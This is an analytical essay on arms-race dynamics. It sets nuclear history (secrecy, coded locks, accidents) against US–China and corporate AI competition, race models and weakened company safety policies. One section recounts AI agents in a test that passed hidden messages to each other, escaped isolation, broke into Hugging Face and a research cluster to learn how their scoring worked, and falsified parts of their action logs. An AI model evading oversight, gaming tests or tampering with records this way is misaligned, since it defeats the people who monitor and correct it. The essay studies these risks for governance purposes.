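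Stationing weapons in allied countries also spread the risk of accidents. In March 1958, after a mishap at an American air base in Morocco, George Vest, a political adviser at the U.S. European Command, wrote that accidents would "naturally increase" as Western Europe filled with nuclear stockpiles. He expected most accidents to happen off American bases, for example when an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons overshot a runway, so he wanted local officials to be prepared. But that would have meant telling allies more about the weapons, which American leaders were reluctant to do.

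### Spying and the reaction to it

Soviet spying spread nuclear technology and helped persuade Congress to pass the broad Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act came too late to protect the plutonium bomb's design, but it stopped American officials from sharing weapons information with Britain, their wartime partner, which built its own bomb anyway.

Secrecy has a mixed record of slowing the spread of weapons. Hatz (2025) reviews several studies of this in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. In one, Katja Grace found that Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success and probably contributed to later censorship. In another, Toby Ord emphasizes how badly Soviet spies defeated the secrecy at Los Alamos. The strongest evidence that secrecy worked is still the withheld paper on graphite, whose publication might have corrected a serious German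 mistake.

Withholding the graphite paper, a specific technical result, did little harm to democratic government. Most of the damage to oversight came from hiding other things, such as radiation releases, experiments on patients and instructions to commanders. Keeping these secret did almost nothing to stop another country from building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage deliberation inside a government and weaken the trust it needs to cooperate with others. A government could therefore guard its centrifuge drawings while letting legislators see its accident reports, although officials who control both may find it convenient to keep both secret.

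### Locks and the concentration of control

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, made it harder for a rogue officer to use a weapon or for allied soldiers to use an American bomb they had seized. They therefore also helped prevent the spread of usable weapons to allies. But they concentrated the power to use the weapons in the few people who could release the codes.

Centralizing the nuclear codes strengthened civilian control but made the country more dependent on one person's judgment. The president gained no new legal power, and officers could still refuse to carry out his order. Centralization also gave planners a reason to distribute codes in advance, in case an attack killed the people who held them.

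Some safeguards protected against a rogue individual by dividing power between people instead of concentrating it. In October 1961 Sandia's engineers recommended coded controls together with a "two-man rule", under which nobody could access a weapon alone. Strategic Air Command had already added a second arming control to its bombers, so a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. The United States applied this principle to bomber crews and missile officers but never to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

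Practicing for quick use created a need for further controls. In the 1980s the Army planned computerized launch exercises for the Pershing II missile in which the countdown would stop one second before takeoff. Stevens thought this made a deliberate unauthorized launch possible and formally dissented from the plan. John Wagner, an Army captain who had worked at Sandia, solved the problem with a safety device in the missile's first stage that responded only to a coded signal.

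### Sharing safety measures with a rival

Each government had an interest in preventing accidents with the other's weapons. Sharing safety technology could help, but explaining how to protect a weapon may also reveal how it works. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study examines this problem through American efforts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including efforts that failed. According to Hatz, Ding found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

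The United States could share the basic idea of a coded lock without much risk. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new American locks in a public speech in December 1962. To fit such a lock to a particular Soviet warhead, however, engineers would have needed to understand the warhead's firing circuits. More complex safety systems require specialists from both countries to work closely together, and each side may then learn things the other wants to hide. Ding's argument implies that rivals can most easily share the simplest measures, which may not be the ones they most need.

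Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear scientists carried this risk in both directions. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recounts them in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In April 1979 a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos and heard about its work on reactor safety and on safeguarding nuclear material. The laboratory kept its visitors away from classified areas, but it did not always know who they were. At a dinner that January, its director, Harold Agnew, had talked with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang without realizing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

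Agnew later visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, the first Westerner to do so. He brought home pieces of rock for American scientists who wanted to know how the ground there transmitted the shock of an explosion. That information would have helped them estimate the size of Chinese tests from a distance.

Hecker credits cooperation with helping China develop a modern system of nuclear regulation and better security for its nuclear material. He rejects the common American belief that China's weapons program succeeded mainly through theft. He once headed one of the laboratories involved, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. His evidence is also stronger that institutions improved than that accidents became rarer, because nobody can measure a reduction in accidents without knowing how many China would otherwise have had.

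Rivalry encouraged some of this cooperation and later obstructed it. In the 1970s the American and Chinese governments saw scientific exchanges as a way to improve relations and balance against the Soviet Union. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the weapons laboratories' joint work with China on nuclear security stopped. Cooperation later resumed in other forms, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security center near Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. In July 2026 experts from both countries met at the center for unofficial talks.

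### A worked example of a common cause

A simple calculation with invented numbers can separate the effect of a common cause from these direct links. Suppose rivalry is equally likely to be intense or mild, and each of the three harms has a 20 percent chance of occurring if rivalry is intense and a 5 percent chance if it is mild. Suppose also that, at either level of rivalry, no harm makes another more or less likely.

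Each harm then has an overall chance of 12.5 percent, halfway between 20 and 5. The chance of all three is:

½ × 0.20³ + ½ × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41 percent

Someone who knew only the 12.5 percent figure and treated the harms as unrelated would calculate 0.125³, or about 0.20 percent. The table gives the other results.

| | Intense rivalry | Mild rivalry | Overall | If the harms were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
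| At least one harm | 48.8% | 14.3% | 31.5% | 33.0% |
| At least two harms | 10.4% | 0.7% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| All three harms | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.41% | 0.20% |

The common cause doubles the chance of all three harms but slightly lowers the chance of at least one. It bunches the harms together without changing their average number, so more periods have several harms and more have none. One harm is therefore a warning about the others. If an accident occurs, the chance that rivalry is intense rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the chance of each other harm rises from 12.5 to 17 percent. Direct links between the harms, such as secrecy that hides accidents, could strengthen the bunching.

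The example also shows why easing rivalry might be worth more than reducing the risk of one harm. Moving from intense to mild rivalry cuts the chance of at least one harm from 48.8 to 14.3 percent. If rivalry stays intense but better engineering reduces only the risk of accidents, from 20 to 5 percent, that chance falls only to 39.2 percent. If the same engineering also centralizes control so much that the risk of unaccountable power rises from 20 to 35 percent, the chance of at least one harm becomes 50.6 percent, higher than the original 48.8. These figures count every harm equally, though, and a government might reasonably accept more centralized control to avoid an accidental nuclear explosion.

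Easing rivalry reduces the harms only if rivalry helps cause them. If the arrival of a powerful new weapon produced both the rivalry and the harms, the harms would still cluster in periods of intense rivalry and the table would look the same, but better relations would not change the 48.8 percent chance of at least one harm. Rivalry could also cause only some of the harms. Its net effect on the number of states with nuclear weapons, for example, is uncertain. If the risk of proliferation is 12.5 percent at either level of rivalry, easing rivalry from intense to mild cuts the chance of at least one harm from 44 to 21 percent.

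## Whether there is an AI race, and how racing would affect safety

The comparison with AI holds only if the rivalry is strong enough to change how the rivals behave. The United States and China clearly compete in AI, as do companies within each country. It is less clear that both countries are racing toward superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Their behavior also depends on what they think the winner would gain, because a competitor that expects to lose everything by coming second will accept more danger to come first.

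### How each side describes the contest

American leaders often talk about winning. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta head Mark Zuckerberg on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

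In September 2026, other American executives, the heads of leading AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called on the industry to slow its most advanced work. But one of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

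The Chinese government objects to describing AI development as a race. Its foreign ministry responded to the executives by criticizing fear-mongering and "vicious competition". In June, a spokesperson had said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, as Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports. In August, the ministry objected to "camp-based confrontation" in response to a report that the United States would tell partner countries not to join overlapping AI initiatives, according to People's Daily's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

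The two presidents have begun to cooperate a little. At the White House that September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and the talks were to begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). That month the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

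Such statements are weak evidence of what either government is doing. A country that thinks it is behind has reason to call for restraint, whatever its plans. In 1946 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on atomic weapons while running a crash program to build one.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and at least in public, they find, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that treat China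 as a threat. The US Air Force similarly stood to gain from a perceived Soviet threat when it gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers.

American policy is not always consistent with a race either. The government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The evidence that China is trying to compete in AI is much stronger than the evidence that it is sprinting to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues do cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and Chinese leaders could be hiding a larger effort. But the missile gap showed how wrong a government can be when it assumes that a rival is hiding its strength.

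In Richardson's model, a spiral requires both sides to react to each other. If only the United States is racing, there is no spiral yet, but American policy could start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

### A general-purpose technology made by companies

An arms race is a competition in weapons, and most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons. The term fits competition in autonomous drones or targeting software, but not competition to sell AI office assistants. Many scholars compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed warfare mainly by spreading through whole economies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this comparison to argue that a country could stay competitive without being first if AI spreads gradually.

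The boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to see from outside, though. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the two uses are often functionally identical. A government may therefore treat a rival's commercial progress as a military threat, which creates a security dilemma even if nobody is building a weapon.

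Competition among AI companies has no close counterpart in the nuclear arms race. Boeing and other contractors competed for government orders, but none could sell nuclear weapons to the public or take over a market by finishing one first. AI companies can win customers and investors by being early. They compete with companies at home as well as abroad, so better relations between the United States and China would remove only part of the pressure on them.

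### What the winner would gain

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. The two countries later settled into mutual deterrence. Some people expect superintelligence to give its holders a more decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have it will "wield complete dominance over those who don't".

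Katzke and Futerman accept this prediction for the sake of argument and ask whether it justifies a race. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it arrived as a rapid leap, since rivals could match gradual progress, and only if it could overcome their nuclear deterrents. But a race under those conditions would be very dangerous, for three reasons.

- **War.** If a rival understood that it was about to lose its deterrent, it might attack the data centers first. If it could steal the research instead, it might see no need to attack, but then the leader would lose its advantage.
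- **Loss of control.** Nobody could easily stop a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies, and a rapid leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Power concentration.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so a race to protect democracy could end it.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. The table shows one state's payoffs in their example.

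| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The state does best by matching its rival. Racing gives it 1 rather than 0 if the rival is sure to race, and holding back gives it 10 rather than 2 if the rival is sure to hold back. If the state thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is above one in nine, about 11 percent, so the state needs very little trust in its rival.

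That result depends on the low value of 2 given to racing alone. If the value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident. If it were above 10, the state would race whatever its rival did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race often have in mind. The disagreement is about how bad a solitary victory would be. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to expect it to be bad, but they do not base the number on any measurement. Their argument also does not rule out competition for more ordinary advantages, and they accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

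### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

In his essay for the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that supporters of a race exaggerate what the winner would gain. He thinks even a much more capable attacker could not safely invade a country with nuclear weapons. To disarm the country, the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at the first attempt, without having tested the whole operation. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defenses became very good, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons already make an invasion extremely dangerous.

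Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. He concedes that he has no good answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues object that he discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can define it, and they argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite analysts who worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers.

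Fearon's argument seems strong for AI that improves on existing military technology, and weaker for a system whose abilities nobody can foresee. Leaders will act on their own beliefs whether or not he is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Belief in the missile gap similarly had real consequences, although the gap did not exist.

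### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence for the period before anyone has superintelligence, in which each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A power might begin with cyberattacks that ruin the training of a new system and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They do not recommend a reckless race, and they warn that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

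Timing makes deterrence by sabotage harder than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but a country sabotaging a rival's AI project must act on a forecast of what the rival's computers will soon be able to do. It acts too late if it underestimates them, and if it overestimates them, it attacks another country over an ordinary commercial project, much as a false warning could have started a nuclear war.

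Critics have also raised practical objections. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed changes the proposal would need before it could deter anyone, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to it with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues, who cite both essays, think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

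Secret sabotage of AI projects is also hard to deter because, as Mueller points out, a victim that does not know who attacked it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate. The threat of sabotage might still slow a race by making victory less certain, but it would do so by keeping both governments close to war, which Katzke and Futerman give as a reason not to race at all.

### Whether faster development could be safer

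The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before the most powerful systems arrive, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far along a rival is or what it intends. Kreps argues that moving through this period quickly and fairly openly would leave less time for miscalculation. She also expects advanced AI to help leaders predict how an adversary would respond to actions such as a blockade.

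The Cold War partly supports her argument, since uncertainty about Soviet forces led to belief in a missile gap and better intelligence ended it. But her argument requires openness as well as speed, because it assumes that governments could observe a rival's test results and computing power. Rendall and colleagues instead expect racing to promote secrecy. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but make it more dangerous.

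Speed also leaves less time for safety work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the pace of competition is itself the problem, because it rewards companies for cutting corners. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason and plan across many fields, to take 15 to 30 years. Someone who expects decades of uncertainty has more reason to want to shorten that period than someone who expects a year or two.

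### The case for staying ahead

Someone can think a race is dangerous and still want the United States to lead it. If only American developers stopped, others would continue, perhaps with less care, and an authoritarian government might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. A lead of a year or two would give American developers time to work on safety, which Aschenbrenner described as the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. He also thought the United States could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

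Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show how persuasive the case for racing can be. In their example, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. They consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so building it looks safer to them, even though it risks human extinction.

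The conclusion changes if American restraint would make China less likely to go ahead. Once that chance falls below 10 percent, holding back is safer. The example also leaves out the other dangers of a race. A 5 percent risk of war and a 6 percent risk of dictatorship at home would bring the total risk of building to about 21 percent, if the risks add up. So the case for staying ahead is strongest if China will proceed regardless, American developers are more careful, and nobody takes away the lead through attack or theft.

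Rendall and colleagues doubt several of these conditions. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumed that China would not start a preventive war and that the United States would treat safety as an important goal. Theft may also help other states narrow the gap. Brundage writes that leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers.

Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that the leader in an AI race would use its lead to be more cautious. The United States did not trade away its atomic monopoly in the 1940s, and it kept building missiles after the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union proved false. A country with a lead can slow down, but the fears that made it race may keep it from doing so.

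### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known mathematical model of how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

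A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 2 and an enmity of 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point. But it now has a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

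If each team knows only its own capability, x, the formula gives a safety level of x/2. Weak teams take more risks because they would probably lose otherwise. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more cautious, its rival could gain by cutting safety to overtake it.

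The table gives the risk of disaster for this case and two variations, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What the two teams know | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 2, enmity 0.5 | µ = 1, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer because losing matters less. A smaller µ shrinks the differences in skill between teams, which makes the race more dangerous because cutting safety becomes a better way to win. More teams can also add risk. The top left figure rises from 0 to 60 percent when there are five teams instead of two.

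The model supports part of the case for staying ahead, because in it a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But it treats the lead as a matter of luck and leaves out what countries do to obtain one. It also assumes that safety measures always slow development and that the competitor with the highest score always wins.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Real research involves luck, so the stronger team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add this to the model for two states. They use the term decisiveness, m, for how reliably a better score leads to victory. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is:

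1 / (1 + e^(−md))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.5, the stronger state wins about 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time if m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins. Knowing a rival's progress can raise or lower the risk, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge makes the race riskier than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In their illustration, this happens when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. At lower values, the states are better off knowing each other's capabilities.

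This result limits Kreps's argument for openness. If the United States and China were far apart, or if luck mattered a lot, better information would probably help. If they were nearly even and believed that a lead of a few weeks would decide the outcome, the same information could lead both to drop precautions. In a historical parallel, the Americans learned from Sputnik that they were a close second, and they hurried their long-delayed satellite program. Their first attempt failed in December 1957, and they succeeded the next month.

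Models also differ on the effect of a large gap between competitors. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) modelled competitors that develop their technology over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this model showed that a larger gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. A bitter rival that is far behind may have little to lose by taking safety risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since its participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They were playing a simplified game, so the result is suggestive at best about governments, but it shows how a lead that lets one side slow down could make the other more reckless.

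### Racing among companies

Companies can race even without a foreign rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on stronger AI. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss and has a better chance of leading the market if it develops stronger AI early. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

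In the main example, the companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing power used for research on stronger AI would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would leave the risk at about 54 percent. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down in response.

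Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would choose that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The model illustrates how a rule could matter if companies race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They accepted safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed. Audits could still make each step safer. In Gan's model, however, the accord does not slow the race, since each company still gains just as much from going faster.

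In the model, the race would also end if every company immediately published its findings on stronger AI, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing findings goes further than letting rivals know who is winning, because it gives them the means to catch up. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also inform foreign rivals. Full publication would also help people who want to misuse AI, so it could reduce the danger of accidents but increase the danger of proliferation.

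## Safety shortcuts, spread and secrecy in AI competition

Race models predict that developers under pressure will loosen their precautions. In 2025 and 2026 two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, rewrote their safety policies to take less careful rivals into account. It is harder to show that competition caused the accidents, leaks and secrecy of those two years, some of which could have happened in any fast-moving industry.

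### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests new models for dangerous abilities and chooses safeguards for them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a clause added in April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

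Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a race to the bottom. The conditions offer some protection, but the one about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little risk, so a company can often argue that its adjustment hardly matters. If a rival's safeguards blocked half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's blocked 90 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be more protective. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would determine how strong the others' safeguards were.

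The clause does not show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching the danger levels described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still working on new rules in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

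GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment in anticipation of the problem.

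Anthropic's new policy includes commitments that depend on its competitors, covering models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions.

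This is similar to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. The policy does not firmly commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in that model. Anthropic writes only that it would strongly consider pausing in that case.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation for the policy change, and notes that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic also said that fixed lists of required controls had proved too rigid, a reason unrelated to rivals. A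 company that wants to move quickly for its own reasons can use its competitors as an excuse, but the policy change is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing alone (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

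There is less evidence about whether companies have tested their models less carefully. In the spring of 2025 The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, and that it had been accused of testing earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Automated tests can cover more cases than people can, so faster testing is not necessarily worse. Still, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that September, Miles Brundage wrote that AI companies could already be seen cutting corners.

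Changes in OpenAI's staff are harder to interpret. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left. People leave companies for many reasons, so the departures are weak evidence about competition.

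### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which can take actions on a computer by themselves, in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

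| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | an internal team noticed some of this activity |
| June 26 to 27 | took control of a shared software service | on-call staff traced an alert to the tests and advised that they need not stop |
| July 4 to 7 | overloaded the service until it failed | staff shut it down, closed some gaps and restarted the tests |
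| July 8 to 13 | set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | did not detect the attack |
| July 19 to 21 | gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | investigated an alert, then told Hugging Face and the public |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, conducted the study with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

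The agents were trying to pass their tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check their methods. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

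OpenAI's explanation does not mention competition. Training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the agents seldom gave up on impossible tasks. The company had also left off safeguards that it gives its customers, partly to measure the models' full abilities, and had not used its monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write down as they work. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company made this estimate after studying the incident. Staff who saw early warnings also failed to tell the people in charge how significant the warnings were.

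Competition might have made these mistakes more likely. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the software service, and a company in less of a hurry might have waited. Its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). With a fixed supply of chips, a company that uses it gets about a sixth less work done, which is a disadvantage in a close race. But an unhurried organization can also neglect routine precautions. NORAD tested software on its live warning computer in 1979 because it had no money for a second one.

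OpenAI's response shows that a company can slow down despite competition. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Separately, it delayed its Astra model, which had played no part in the attack, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. The delay was limited, and by mid-November OpenAI had released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

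Other companies may have had similar accidents without noticing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

### Safeguards against a system that looks for gaps

The incident resembles a nuclear near miss in that people missed early signs, a test affected the outside world, and several protections failed one after another. But the protections failed for a different reason. At Goldsboro, one event, the breakup of the aircraft, set off several of the bomb's arming devices. At OpenAI, agents searched for ways around the controls. When staff closed the first routes to the internet, agents found another within about a day of the restart.

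The methods that made bombs safer work less well against an AI agent that can look for ways around them. A strong link on a warhead only has to withstand physical hazards such as fire and impact. Combining safety systems also helps less if their failures are not independent. An agent that finds one gap could use it to search for the next and, unlike the two bombs that fell at Goldsboro, could tell other agents what it has learned.

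A misaligned system may also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. Wreckage from a crash can also mislead investigators, as it did at first with the second Goldsboro bomb, but only by accident. However, investigators could read the reasoning behind many of the agents' actions, which made it easier to establish why the attack happened.

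The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of this shows that they sought power or freedom for its own sake. Some refused to join the attack because they recognized it as unethical. Anthropic's policy describes a more serious danger, still only a forecast, in which AI systems that a company relies on for its own research tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control to such systems as the one major danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have.

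### Theft and training on a rival's outputs

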